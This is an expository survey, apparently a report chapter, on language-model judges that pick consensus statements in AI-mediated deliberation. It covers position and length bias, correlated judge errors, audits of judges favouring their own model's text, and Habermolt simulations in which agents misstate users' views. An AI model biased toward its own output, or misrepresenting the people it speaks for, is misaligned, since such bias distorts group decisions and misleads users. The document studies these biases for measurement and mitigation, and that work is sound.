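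When two drafts are nearly equal, choosing the worse one lowers the group's mean rating only slightly. But two drafts with the same mean rating can disappoint different members, and with position bias, the order of the drafts would determine which members those are. Position bias would also systematically favour one kind of draft if the prompt always listed, for example, the revised statements last.

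### What is lost by keeping only consistent verdicts

The usual remedy for order bias is to judge each pair of statements in both orders and keep only the verdicts that agree, as Low and colleagues did. This makes the remaining verdicts more trustworthy, but it doesn't help the judge choose between two statements when its verdicts disagree.

The results of Shaik and colleagues show the trade-off. On JudgeBench, their judges' first verdicts were correct for 60–69% of the pairs that survived the swap and 47–51% of those that didn't. Take a judge within those ranges that flips on 37 of 100 pairs, and is right on 65% of the stable pairs and 49% of the others:

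| Method | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order only | 59 | 41 | 0 |
| Both orders, inconsistent verdicts dropped | 41 | 22 | 37 |
| Both orders, coin toss for inconsistent verdicts | 59 | 41 | 0 |

Dropping the inconsistent verdicts raises the judge's apparent accuracy from 59% to 65%, but the judge makes no additional correct choices. The second pass only identifies the 37 pairs on which the judge is guessing. This is useful if participants then decide those pairs, but much less useful if the system must choose by itself. Over a third of the consistent verdicts are still wrong.

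*Judging the Judges* (2026) measured the benefit of this method with a rule that turned disagreements into ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved by 4.7 percentage points, while the changes for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama were between 0.7 and 3.0 points and not statistically significant. The models that reversed their judgments most often benefited because the rule gave them ties. A group that needs one statement would still have to break those ties, even if they count towards a benchmark score.

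Dropping inconsistent verdicts can also change the winner. Suppose a judge compares six drafts. Draft P beats U in both orders, but the verdict changes with the order in all of P's other comparisons. Draft Q beats R, S and T consistently and loses to U consistently, and every remaining pair is inconsistent. If the system drops the inconsistent pairs, P has the highest win rate because its only remaining comparison is a win, while Q has won three out of four. If inconsistent pairs count as half a win for each draft, Q beats P by 3.5 points to 3.

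Designers can avoid discarding verdicts by estimating the order effect and removing it. *DIAL* (2026) takes this approach and then calibrates the judges to a limited number of human comparisons. In the simplest version, a Bradley–Terry model gets an extra term β for the advantage of coming first. If draft *i* appears first, the log-odds that it beats draft *j* are

sᵢ − sⱼ + β.

The fit uses every verdict, and the designer ranks the drafts only by their strengths *s*. However, using a single β assumes that the slot has the same advantage everywhere. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges leaned towards the first slot by +0.20 when assessing relevance and by +0.06 when assessing naturalness, and that the lean also varied between languages.

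Running every comparison in both orders doubles the computation. Shaik and colleagues tried to avoid this by using a model's internal activity just before its first verdict to predict whether the verdict would flip when the order was swapped. On JudgeBench, their predictor rated a pair that flipped as riskier than one that didn't 62% to 85% of the time. A designer could repeat only the risky comparisons, but this requires access to the model's internals, and the team did not test how much computation it would save.

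### Separating a length bias from a real preference

Verbosity bias means favouring longer texts more than people do, so a test for it has to compare how much length affects the judge's judgements with how much it affects people's judgements of the same texts.

Mikhailov and colleagues found that language model judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of cases, while people chose it in 60.2%. People therefore shared about two thirds of the judges' lean towards long answers, measured from an even split, and the remaining 4.7 points were the judges' excess. For overall quality, the excess was 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other, and it disappeared (−0.2 points) when the lengths differed by less than 25%. In Hindi, where people favoured long answers especially often, the judges chose them slightly less often than people did.

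Norman and colleagues found almost no verbosity bias. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges on MT-Bench. They warn that they used only one prompt and one measure. Their measure also doesn't account for which answers people preferred. If people tend to prefer longer answers, a judge whose verdicts have zero correlation with length will underrate long answers.

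*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias by subtracting a judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer from its accuracy on pairs where they preferred the longer one. The difference can suggest a bias even when the judge picks the longer answer as often as people do. Say people prefer the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs, and a judge agrees with them on 48 of those 60 and 28 of the other 40. Its accuracy is 80% on the first group and 70% on the second, a gap of 10 points. But it picks the longer answer 48 times in the first group and 12 times in the second, for a total of 60, the same as people.

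These comparisons still can't show that length itself caused the judge's choice, because longer texts usually contain more. *One Bias After Another* (2026) varied length more directly, by having a model rewrite solutions to maths problems at two to three times the length while keeping the same answer. Of the five reward models it tested, one picked the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was verbose and 50% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise, including one that picked it 81% of the time when it was concise and 56% when it was verbose. Scoring texts one at a time therefore doesn't prevent length bias in a selector, and the bias can favour short texts.

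Length bias can also be measured using only pairs that people rated equally. *AudioJudge* (2025) did this for spoken answers and found that every model tested preferred the longer one. The bias hardly affected the ranking of the systems that produced the answers, because it mattered mainly when answers were close in quality. But a selector for consensus statements has to choose between candidates that are close in quality, so the bias could affect which one it picks.

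*Length-controlled scoring* tries to remove the effect statistically. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a version from 2024 that fits a regression to a judge's preferences and then leaves out the length term. In the Bradley–Terry notation, with ℓ for length and γ for the judge's length effect, the log-odds that draft *i* beats draft *j* become

sᵢ − sⱼ + γ(ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ),

and the corrected score sets γ to zero. For predicting endorsement, it would be better to replace the judge's γ with the one estimated from people's ratings. Suppose a judge gives a 180-word draft a 70% chance of beating a 120-word draft, which is a log-odds of 0.85. If the length term contributes 0.6 of this, removing it lowers the chance to 56%. If the same difference in length is worth 0.4 to people, the right correction gives 66%.

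Tessler and colleagues found a length effect in participants' ratings and rankings of consensus statements. Having a model judge score the same statements would allow its length effect to be compared with theirs. The model's bias may favor shorter statements, since Boehmer and colleagues found that language models tended to overrate short, generic ones. An easier precaution is to have the generator keep all its drafts to a similar length, such as 110 to 135 words. The excess preference for long answers that Mikhailov and colleagues measured disappeared at length differences of that size.

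### When judges agree with each other but not with people

Agreement among several judges is not a reliable safeguard against bias, because judges can share errors, as the reward models in an ensemble can.

Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, studied agreement between language-model judges using 105,600 evaluations. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored the answers of 32 models to 100 writing tasks, at 11 settings for randomness. The judges ranked the models almost identically by average score, with a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation on individual answers was only 0.72.

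The judges' averages agree so well partly because averaging over 100 tasks smooths out their differences, and partly because the models' average scores ranged widely, from 1.2 to 7.8 out of 10. Neither applies when a selector chooses among similar drafts on one question. The judges also agreed less about better models' answers, with a correlation of 0.81 for models without instruction training and 0.76 for reasoning models at the least random setting. Good answers may be harder to tell apart, which would lower the correlation without any change in how the judges work.

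Much of the agreement came from shared instructions. When each judge recalled relevant knowledge and wrote its own scoring criteria, the correlations for two models' answers averaged 0.22 and 0.25. They rose to 0.54 and 0.70 when each judge wrote its own criteria under the same five headings, such as content and style.

One task in Song and colleagues' study was to write an investment pitch for a tutoring company in China. The judges all gave the result more than 9 out of 10, missing that a 2021 policy had banned the business model. When they had to recall relevant knowledge before scoring, their scores were 9.9, 6.5 and 3.7. Similarly, several judges could give high scores to a well-written consensus statement that leaves out a condition one member's support depends on. The study had no human ratings, so it shows that the agreement was fragile but not which scores people would have endorsed.

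Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, compared language-model judges with human experts. They found the parts of a scoring rubric on which five judges disagreed most, had a model clarify them, and had the judges score the same texts again. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judges' agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change (−0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement showed an effect that met the criteria set in advance.

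Han and Kim suggest that a model may interpret an ambiguous instruction in a way the human raters didn't have in mind. In the earlier five-person example, "broad support" could mean the highest average, which selects C, or the fewest strong objections, which selects B. Clarifying the instruction could make every judge choose B, but it can't show whether the group wants B or C.

The best evidence on panels comes from Mikhailov and colleagues. Their five most accurate judges agreed with each other more than with people, at 0.46 against 0.28 after correcting for chance. All five gave the same wrong verdict on 8.9% of comparisons. If their errors were independent, their average error rate of 38% would make all five wrong together on less than 1%. Only one annotator labelled each pair, so some of the shared errors may be unusual human judgments instead of model mistakes. A majority vote of the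 five was slightly less accurate than the best single judge, at 48.9 against 49.4 on a 100-point accuracy measure.

Using judges from different companies may reduce self-preference, but it did little to make these judges independent in general. Models from the same family agreed with each other barely more than models from different families (0.30 versus 0.29).

According to the formula for shared error, a larger panel helps little when its judges tend to make the same errors. If one judge's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with a group's true approval, averaging the predictions of five such judges raises the correlation to 0.79 when their errors are independent. If half of the error variance is common to all the judges, five reach 0.60 and an unlimited number would reach only 0.63. Participants' ratings of a sample of drafts would show which case applies. They could also be used to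 correct a shared error, which adding judges would not reveal.

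## Bias audits: judges that favour their own model's text

Low and colleagues explain that Habermolt uses a single model, Gemini 3 Flash, both to write the consensus statements and to rank them for the users' agents. Such a judge might favour a statement because its own model wrote it. This bias is harder to audit than position or length bias. Researchers can test for those by swapping two drafts or padding one out, but they can't change who wrote a text without changing the text, so they need an outside standard to compare the judge's verdicts with.

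### Measuring the excess

Researchers measure self-preference as the rate at which a judge prefers its own model's text minus the rate at which people prefer the same text (or at which it is better by some other independent standard). Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of statements, each with one statement from its own model and one from another, and picks its own model's statement 65 times. If the group's members prefer that model's statement in 60 of the pairs, the judge's self-preference is 5 percentage points. Comparing the judge's choices with an even split would overstate it as 15 points.

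Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) divide this excess into two parts in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. The judge in the example might pick its own model's statement in 49 of the 60 pairs where people preferred it, and in 16 of the 40 where they didn't. It would then have given its own model 16 wins that people didn't and missed 11 that they did, for a net excess of 5.

Ordinary mistakes can also produce an excess. If a judge gets 30% of pairs wrong, whoever wrote the statements, and its own model's statements deserve to win 40% of the time, it will pick them 46% of the time (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3), an excess of 6 points. If they deserve to win 60% of the time, it will pick them 54% of the time, a shortfall of 6 points. Random error therefore looks like self-preference when the judge's model usually writes the worse statement, and like bias against its own model when it usually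 writes the better one.

Differences in answer quality can also make a judge's bias towards its own family look larger or smaller than it is. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) judge one another's answers. The Qwen judges supported Qwen's answers 16 points more than those of other families, while for the Yi judges the difference was about zero. But Qwen's answers were the strongest in the study and Yi's the weakest. When the team instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, the Qwen and Yi judges each supported their own family's answers 7.6 points more than other judges did.

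Most audits use other models as the standard because human ratings are expensive. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared each judge's support for its own family with the average support from the other judges. A Gemma judge supported its own family 3.8 points more than the other judges did and a Llama judge 2.6 points more, while a Qwen judge supported its own family 2.8 points less. Such a comparison only measures how a judge differs from other models, so it can't detect a preference they all share.

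### Self-recognition and the sanity check

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models favoured their own news summaries, and that models better at recognising their own text favoured it more. This correlation suggests that recognition causes the preference but doesn't establish it, because something else, such as familiar wording, might lead a model both to recognise its own text and to rate it higher.

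In January 2026, Roytburg and colleagues questioned whether such experiments had measured self-preference at all. They repeated four earlier experiments, including the one on news summaries, with 16 models and nine datasets. They looked at cases where the judge's own text was worse than a competing text, so a vote for it would be undeserved. For each case, they found another model's text that had lost to the same competitor and measured how likely the judge was to vote for that text instead. For example, if a judge picks its own losing texts 40% of the time and other models' losing texts 37% of the time, at most 3 percentage points can be self-preference.

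On average, this control removed 89.6% of the bias that the original methods would have measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The drop is so large partly because the original measure counted every undeserved vote as bias, so even a judge that chose at random would have scored 50%.

The results for news summaries are the most relevant to consensus statements, which also condense other people's words. On one set of articles, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries 49% of the time, but it voted for other models' inferior summaries 18 percentage points more often. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern. These results make the original finding look much weaker, but they don't prove that the GPT models were biased against themselves, because each test used only 59 to 173 summaries and GPT-5 decided which ones were inferior.

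Some self-preference remained after the control. Gemma 2 9B favoured its own losing answers to general instructions by 23 points, and Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers to maths problems by 20. The matching is imperfect, since one losing text can be much closer to winning than another. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by comparing the judges' overall success rates with those of the models matched to them, and found a correlation of 0.85.

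### How much the bias varies between models

Three studies from April 2026 found self-preference in many judges, but not all. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 questions, and used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score every answer. They then asked each model to compare its own answer with others that had nearly the same score. To measure self-preference, they took the rate at which a model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, and subtracted the rate at which it chose a designated answer when comparing two other models' answers.

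| Judge | Chose its own answer in both orders | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74% | 43% | +31 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 34% | +23 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 40% | 37% | +2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 42% | −23 points |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no difference. Better models were not reliably fairer.

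The baseline controls for less than Yang and colleagues claim. They designated each of the two other answers in turn, so a consistent verdict counted as a choice of the designated answer exactly half the time. The baseline is therefore half the share of consistent verdicts, whatever kind of answer the judge prefers. If a judge prefers long answers and its own model happens to write them, it would appear to favour itself even if it treated other models' long answers the same way. To rule this out, the team would have needed to check how often other judges chose the same answers.

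In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found self-preference even when judges graded medical answers against written criteria. A small Gemma model overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points, while Llama models showed no strong preference. The bias was lower on criteria that are easier to verify, such as whether the answer followed an instruction. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models caption 4,500 images and score the captions. Every model favoured its own captions, after adjusting for how generous each judge was and how well each model's captions scored on average.

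### Telling the judge who wrote the text

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (August 2026) separated authorship from writing style by having models select sentences rather than write them. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences, 30 times over. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one.

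Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score, by up to 1.09 points. Most of this difference disappeared once the team accounted for how generous each judge was and how good each model's selections were. The remaining excess was 0.18 points with all ten judges, and 0.003 (−0.05 to 0.06) without two that gave nearly everything the same scores. When the team let the effect vary by judge, the average was again not significant, but the standard deviation between judges was 0.4 to 0.6 points. A single judge could therefore still be substantially biased even though the average is near zero.

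In the second experiment, the team paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally. They showed each selection to the judge once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false. Selections scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own, and the true author made no significant difference. Compared with the unlabelled scores, six of the ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease.

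The team repeated the label test with research proposals that another model had all rewritten in one style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

These results show that a label alone can change a judge's verdict. They are weaker evidence that judges don't favour their own model's text when it is unlabelled, because the judges in the first experiment read only sentences from the shared list. If self-preference comes mainly from familiar wording, that experiment removed its main cause.

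In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found that models clearly favoured their own ordinary prose even when the answers were unlabelled. Eight recent models each answered 620 questions from doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question. The team compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average while the others ranked them at about 4.7.

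Random error is unlikely to explain GPT-5.6 Sol's result. An unreliable judge would tend to rank its own answers near 4.5, the middle of the list, which is about where the other judges ranked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers.

Showing the models' names reduced the average effect slightly, by 0.09 places. This seems to conflict with the label experiment, but the two studies used different labels. Chae and colleagues told the judge directly that the work was its own, while Ansari and colleagues displayed names such as "GPT-5.6 Sol", which a model may not identify as its own. A label may also have less effect when the judge ranks eight texts side by side than when it scores one text alone.

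Roytburg and colleagues varied the author of the text while keeping the judge the same. Ansari and colleagues gave the same text to different judges, which is more useful to a designer choosing a selector because it measures whether a different judge would have picked a different statement. This comparison doesn't show which judge was right, and Ansari and colleagues had not finished collecting doctors' ratings of the answers.

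### One author or several

If one model wrote every draft, as in the experiments of Bakker and colleagues, a judge that adds the same bonus to all of its own model's texts leaves the ranking unchanged, so authorship alone can't decide which draft wins.

But the drafts can still differ in how closely they resemble what the judge's model would usually write. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave each word or word fragment about twice the probability in answers from their own model family as in answers from another family. When they accounted for this difference, their estimate of same-family preference fell by 61%. They don't treat this as proof that predictability causes the preference, since a judge may also find good text easier to predict. If predictability does cause it, a judge can also favour the most typical of several drafts by a single author.

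The average loss might be small. Suppose the bonus for familiar phrasing varies between drafts half as much as their true approval does, and is unrelated to it. If the judge makes no other errors, the ranking gain from 16 drafts falls from 1.77*s* to 1.58*s*. But the same kind of draft would benefit every time, and adding participants wouldn't help because the error is shared. A group whose best compromise needs an unusual idea or awkward wording would lose the most.

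A judge could also favour the opinions its model tends to express. The story experiment is somewhat reassuring, because judges showed no average preference for their own models' choices of content, even though those choices were distinctive. A simple classifier could identify which of the ten models had made a selection with about 50% accuracy, against 10% by chance. Judges might still favour their own models' political opinions.

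When several models write drafts, a bonus for authorship can decide the outcome. Suppose a pool has eight drafts from the judge's own model and eight equally good ones from another, and the judge adds a fixed bonus to its own model's scores. If the scores otherwise follow the same normal distribution, the results are as follows:

| How often the judge picks its own model's draft from an equally good pair | Chance that its own model supplies the winner |
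|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 58% |
| 60% | 66% |
| 65% | 74% |

The judge's bonus for its own model's text has a larger effect in the pool than in a single pair because the best drafts from each side vary less than individual drafts do. Low and colleagues ran into this problem in their own evaluation, where a GPT judge's win rates swung depending on whether GPT or Gemini had written each statement.

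When a pool mixes human and machine drafts, participants who submit their own could be at a disadvantage whichever company's model is the judge. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges preferred AI-written medical answers to human ones, largely because of their length and wording. Designers who still want several authors for variety need to audit the judge more carefully.

### What the remedies remove

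The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a family that wrote none of the drafts. A smaller model from the same company may not be independent enough. Awuni and colleagues never let a model judge its own answers, yet support for answers from the same family was 6.7 points higher on average. An outside judge can also be biased. In the caption study, InternVL2.5-8B favoured captions by LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3.5-Vision and marked down those by GPT-4o.

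Hiding authorship is easy and prevents the effect of labels. But removing names may not be enough if a model writes a statement and then judges it in the same conversation, because the earlier messages act as a label marking the statement as the model's own. Starting a new conversation for the judging avoids this, though it doesn't remove the preference that Ansari and colleagues measured, since their judges saw no names.

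Rewriting all the drafts in one style could remove wording that is familiar to the judge. Roytburg and colleagues reran one earlier test of this, on reading comprehension, and found no excess self-preference in two of the three judges after applying their control, so paraphrasing had little to fix there. Rewriting consensus statements may also change what people are willing to support, so participants would have to vote on the wording the judge assessed. It is safer to use rewriting as a check. If the winner changes when another model rewrites the drafts, the choice probably depended on wording, and participants should decide between the two leading drafts.

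Changing the judge's instructions only partly reduces self-preference. Yang and colleagues asked four strongly biased judges to choose the better answer on each of five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and took the majority choice. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but most of the improvement came from one model, whose bias fell by 70%. Asking judges to explain their reasoning first gave mixed results, both in this study and in the one by Roytburg and colleagues. Written criteria also made little difference to the effect that Ansari and colleagues measured, which was 1.22 places with them and 1.26 without. The results of Pombal and colleagues suggest using criteria that the judge can verify, such as whether a statement contains a condition that a participant called essential.

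A panel reduces the effect of any single judge's bias. Averaging the ranks given by eight judges cuts GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage in the medical study from 2.94 places to 0.37. Some bias remains because judges favour their own models by different amounts, so the effects don't cancel out. GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth in the panel's ranking, but the published averages imply that it would drop to fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 5, if the panel excluded every judge's rank for its own answer. Excluding those ranks is easy when the system records which model wrote each draft.

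The make-up of a panel also affects its verdicts. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of verdicts changed when they replaced a panel balanced across model families with one in which a judge shared a family with just one of the two candidates. Koyama and colleagues reduced the bias in caption scores by combining several models, using a statistical procedure to select and weight them. They report that the panel still performed well.

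### When every judge has the same preference

The main objection to outside judges and mixed panels is that models from different companies may favour the same kinds of text. Suppose people choose a model's statement over a human mediator's 50% of the time, the model's own judge chooses it 65% of the time, and judges from four other families each choose it 62% of the time. Comparing the model's own judge only with the other judges would show a seemingly harmless excess of 3 points, although its excess over people is 15. Replacing it with any of the others would remove only 3 of those 15 points.

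*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared judges' ratings with people's. The judges' ratings of wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with text length, against 0.44 for human raters. Judges' ratings of a model's behaviour also matched that model's description of itself in ways that human ratings did not. Combining the judges or reversing the order of the texts would correct neither problem.

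In a limited check, Blair and Larson scored consensus statements with the Gemma model that had written them and again with a Llama model. Picking the best of several drafts scored higher than their version of the Habermas Machine's method under both models, so the result didn't depend on Gemma scoring its own text. But both scores measured how predictable the statements were, not whether people endorsed them.

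Human ratings can separate a shared preference from a real difference in quality, but small biases take a lot of data to detect. In the opening example, the judge and the group disagreed on 27 of 100 pairs. At that rate, an audit would need about 840 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the judge picks its own model's text 5 percentage points more often than the group does. A 15-point difference would need about 90 pairs. A designer could collect that many by asking participants to compare a few drafts by different authors at the end of each session.

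## Simulated deliberations: comparing ways of choosing the winner

Researchers can also compare selectors in simulated deliberations, where models represent the participants, vote on the drafts and often grade the winner as well. Researchers can then easily try many ways of choosing a winner on the same opinions. Without human ratings, these simulations can show that a result changes with the judge or the rule, but not that people would endorse the winner.

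### Ten methods on Habermolt

By May 2026, Habermolt had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Its agents write the candidate statements as well as ranking them, and Low and colleagues worried that writing to win would get in the way of writing to represent the user. To find out, they took the opinions and user profiles from ten deliberations and produced statements in ten ways, which fall into four groups:

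- *One draft.* Gemini 3 Flash read all the opinions and wrote one statement. A baseline prompt asked for the position that the majority would endorse. A second prompt asked for specific mechanisms and actions, and a third for a position that a large minority or slim majority held passionately.
- *Platform drafts.* The agents had written and ranked these over several weeks. The team counted the same rankings with the Schulze method, as the platform does, and with Bradley–Terry.
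- *Drafts from one author.* Gemini wrote 15 drafts, and the agents ranked them.
- *Drafts tied to one opinion each.* Each agent proposed a statement built around its own user's view. The team then tried three selectors on this pool: Bradley–Terry, a model judge that picked the most broadly acceptable of the top three, and a rule that took the most disagreeable statement.

GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the results. For each agent, a judge read the user's profile and opinion and decided whether the method's statement or the baseline represented the user better. The win rate is the share of verdicts that favored the method, counting only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the two statements changed. The judges also scored each statement from 1 to 5 on how actionable it was.

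| Method | Win rate, GPT | Win rate, Claude | Actionability, GPT / Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft, baseline prompt | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One draft, "be specific" | 0.26 | 0.87 | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| One draft, "strongest position" | 0.42 | 0.71 | 1.7 / 1.1 |
| Platform drafts, Schulze | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Platform drafts, Bradley–Terry | 0.57 | 0.88 | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| 15 diverse drafts, Bradley–Terry | 0.24 | 0.36 | 2.3 / 1.8 |
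| 15 strong positions, Bradley–Terry | 0.14 | 0.23 | 1.9 / 1.3 |
| One-opinion drafts, Bradley–Terry | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.8 / 1.5 |
| One-opinion drafts, model judge | 0.23 | 0.42 | 1.9 / 1.3 |
| One-opinion drafts, most disagreeable | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.9 / 1.2 |

With both judges, the Schulze method did slightly better than Bradley–Terry on the platform's own rankings. The two rules get the same score when they pick the same statement, so the 0.05 gap comes entirely from deliberations where they picked different ones. There were only ten deliberations, so this is very weak evidence for either rule.

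The pool of drafts mattered far more than the rule. Bradley–Terry had a win rate of 0.57 or 0.88 with the platform's drafts, but 0.24 or 0.36 with the 15 diverse ones. The prompt for the diverse drafts asked for statements that would appeal to different coalitions, so the pool may have contained no broadly acceptable statement for any rule to select.

The last three rows of the table use the same pool of candidates and differ only in the selector. Letting a model judge choose among the top three raised the win rate by 0.03 with one grader and 0.05 with the other. Both sensible selectors beat the deliberately contrary one, but all three did worse than the baseline, which had no selection step.

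The platform's high scores may also be partly due to the test itself. The graders read the same profile and opinion that Habermolt's agents use to rank statements, so a high score partly reflects that Gemini, GPT and Claude interpret a profile in similar ways. If the profile misrepresents the user, all three can favour the wrong statement.

### One draft, two opposite verdicts

The two judges disagreed most about the "be specific" draft. GPT preferred the baseline for about three agents in four, while Claude preferred the specific draft for almost nine in ten. With GPT as the judge, Habermolt's voting system is clearly more representative than a single specific draft. With Claude as the judge, the specific draft, written in one model call, comes within 0.06 of the whole system and is much more actionable. The choice of judge could therefore affect whether a system of agents that write and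 vote seems worth building.

A routine check of agreement between the judges would have missed this. Ranking the ten methods by win rate gives almost the same order for both judges, with a correlation of 0.92. The main difference is the baseline, which ranks third for GPT and fifth for Claude. The filter for consistent verdicts may add to the disagreement, since the judges may have been inconsistent about different agents, in which case the filter removed different users for each judge.

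Averaging the judges' results also hides the problem. The specific draft's average win rate of 0.57 suggests a narrow win over the baseline, but neither judge's own win rate was close to even. Low and colleagues conclude in their main text that agents don't recognise the specific statement as their own, but only GPT's verdicts support that.

The team had added Claude as a second judge because the win rates under GPT changed substantially depending on which model wrote the statements. They also had Gemini write all the new statements, so that neither judge would grade its own model's text. (Users can connect agents that run on other models, so one of these may still have written a winning statement on the platform.) Using Gemini addressed self-preference, but the verdicts on the specific draft show that results can still depend heavily on the judge when neither judge's own model wrote the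 statements.

A small test with users would probably show which judge was closer, while adding more judges might not. Suppose ten users, one from each deliberation, compared the specific draft with the baseline. If 26% of users prefer the specific draft, the chance that six or more of the ten would choose it is about 2%. If 87% prefer it, the chance that five or fewer would choose it is below 1%.

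### Representative but vague

The actionability scale describes each level. A statement at level 2 gives a direction, such as making AI systems transparent, without saying who must do what. A statement at level 4 names an actor, an action and at least one binding detail, such as a deadline, so that a civil servant could draft a regulation from it. The statements that won the Schulze count averaged 2.2 with GPT and 1.5 with Claude, while the "be specific" drafts averaged 3.9 and 2.9.

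Low and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between broad appeal and specificity. A statement that feels close to everyone has to stay near what they already share, and naming an institution or a deadline gives somebody a reason to object. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys compare the process to a popularity contest that produces bland statements nobody objects to. Habermolt produced such statements even though its agents are instructed to rank vague ones low.

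The size of the trade-off again depends on the judge. Choosing the specific draft instead of the Schulze winner lowers the win rate by 0.36 with GPT as the judge, but by only 0.06 with Claude. The actionability scores also depended on the instructions. With an earlier prompt that didn't describe the score levels, 95% of Claude's scores were 2.

Low and colleagues suggest rewriting the winning statement to make it more specific. The group would then publish a text that nobody had ranked, and people who accepted a general principle might reject a deadline added in the rewrite. A second vote, between the original and the rewritten statement, would show how much support the added detail lost.

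### Ballots that users rarely check

Habermolt lets users correct their agents' opinions and rankings, and recalculates the winner after each change. These corrections could provide the human check that simulations lack, but only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform ever revised one. Some of the other 83 may have been satisfied and others may never have looked, but the platform can't distinguish between these two groups.

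The few corrections suggest that agents can misstate views in a consistent direction. Several users softened claims that were too strong, for example by changing "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" infrastructure, or "always" to "generally". Others added considerations their agent had left out. This may be partly because the platform tells agents to open with a clear claim and avoid hedging phrases or presenting both sides. About half of the recorded corrections followed an email that pointed users to opinions at high risk of being wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how common such errors are.

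Agents also tended to write alike. The team measured how similar in meaning the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from memory and 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions from memory opened with the same four words. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, and the users interviewed may have differed from the others. But if a model fills gaps in users' profiles with its own usual answer, the ballots will share an error that could make the winner look more popular than it is.

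Low and Duys acknowledge that running several agents is also a way to manipulate the result. The Schulze method's independence of clones does not prevent this, because it applies to duplicate statements, not duplicate voters.

### When a poor stand-in makes no difference

Low and colleagues had no record of how their users would have ranked the statements. Jarrett and colleagues could compare their models with real participants, but only on the critiques they had written. Using data from the Habermas Machine's experiments, they trained models with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters to predict the critique a given participant would write of a draft. They then replaced one or all of a group's critiques with the models' versions and had the mediator revise the draft again.

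The trained models' outputs ranged from vague to quite specific. For example, one participant supported a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger model's output included the same concern, while the smaller model's output contained only agreement with the draft and praise for its nuance.

The participants' predicted agreement with the revised statement fell little or not at all when the trained models supplied the critiques, but fell significantly when untrained models did. A reward model made these predictions and a second model compared the revised statements, so no participant rated them.

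Replacing only one person's critique was a weak test. As measured by the second model, even the smallest untrained model came within about 13% of the best possible result, compared with 30% when it replaced the whole group. Jarrett and colleagues attribute this to the mediator, which tended to disregard unusual critiques. A stand-in can therefore pass a test of equal outcomes because the procedure gives the person little influence, which is most likely for people with unusual views. A test could guard against this by also measuring how much the outcome changes when the person's real contribution is left out.

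The team call for human validation and say such models are meant for simulation, not as substitutes for human accountability. Their models also don't cast ballots. Testing an agent that ranks statements would require users to rank the same statements without seeing the agent's choices.

### Lawmaker agents and five rounds of drafts

Public records can partly replace a user's profile when the people represented are politicians. For the dissertation *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) built agents for 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties. Augmented democracy is the idea of using software agents to extend political participation. Each agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and drew on a structured database of the lawmaker's votes and speeches and the party's documents from 2003 to 2023. The test covered 12 legislative projects that Swiss voters decided between 2024 and 2026.

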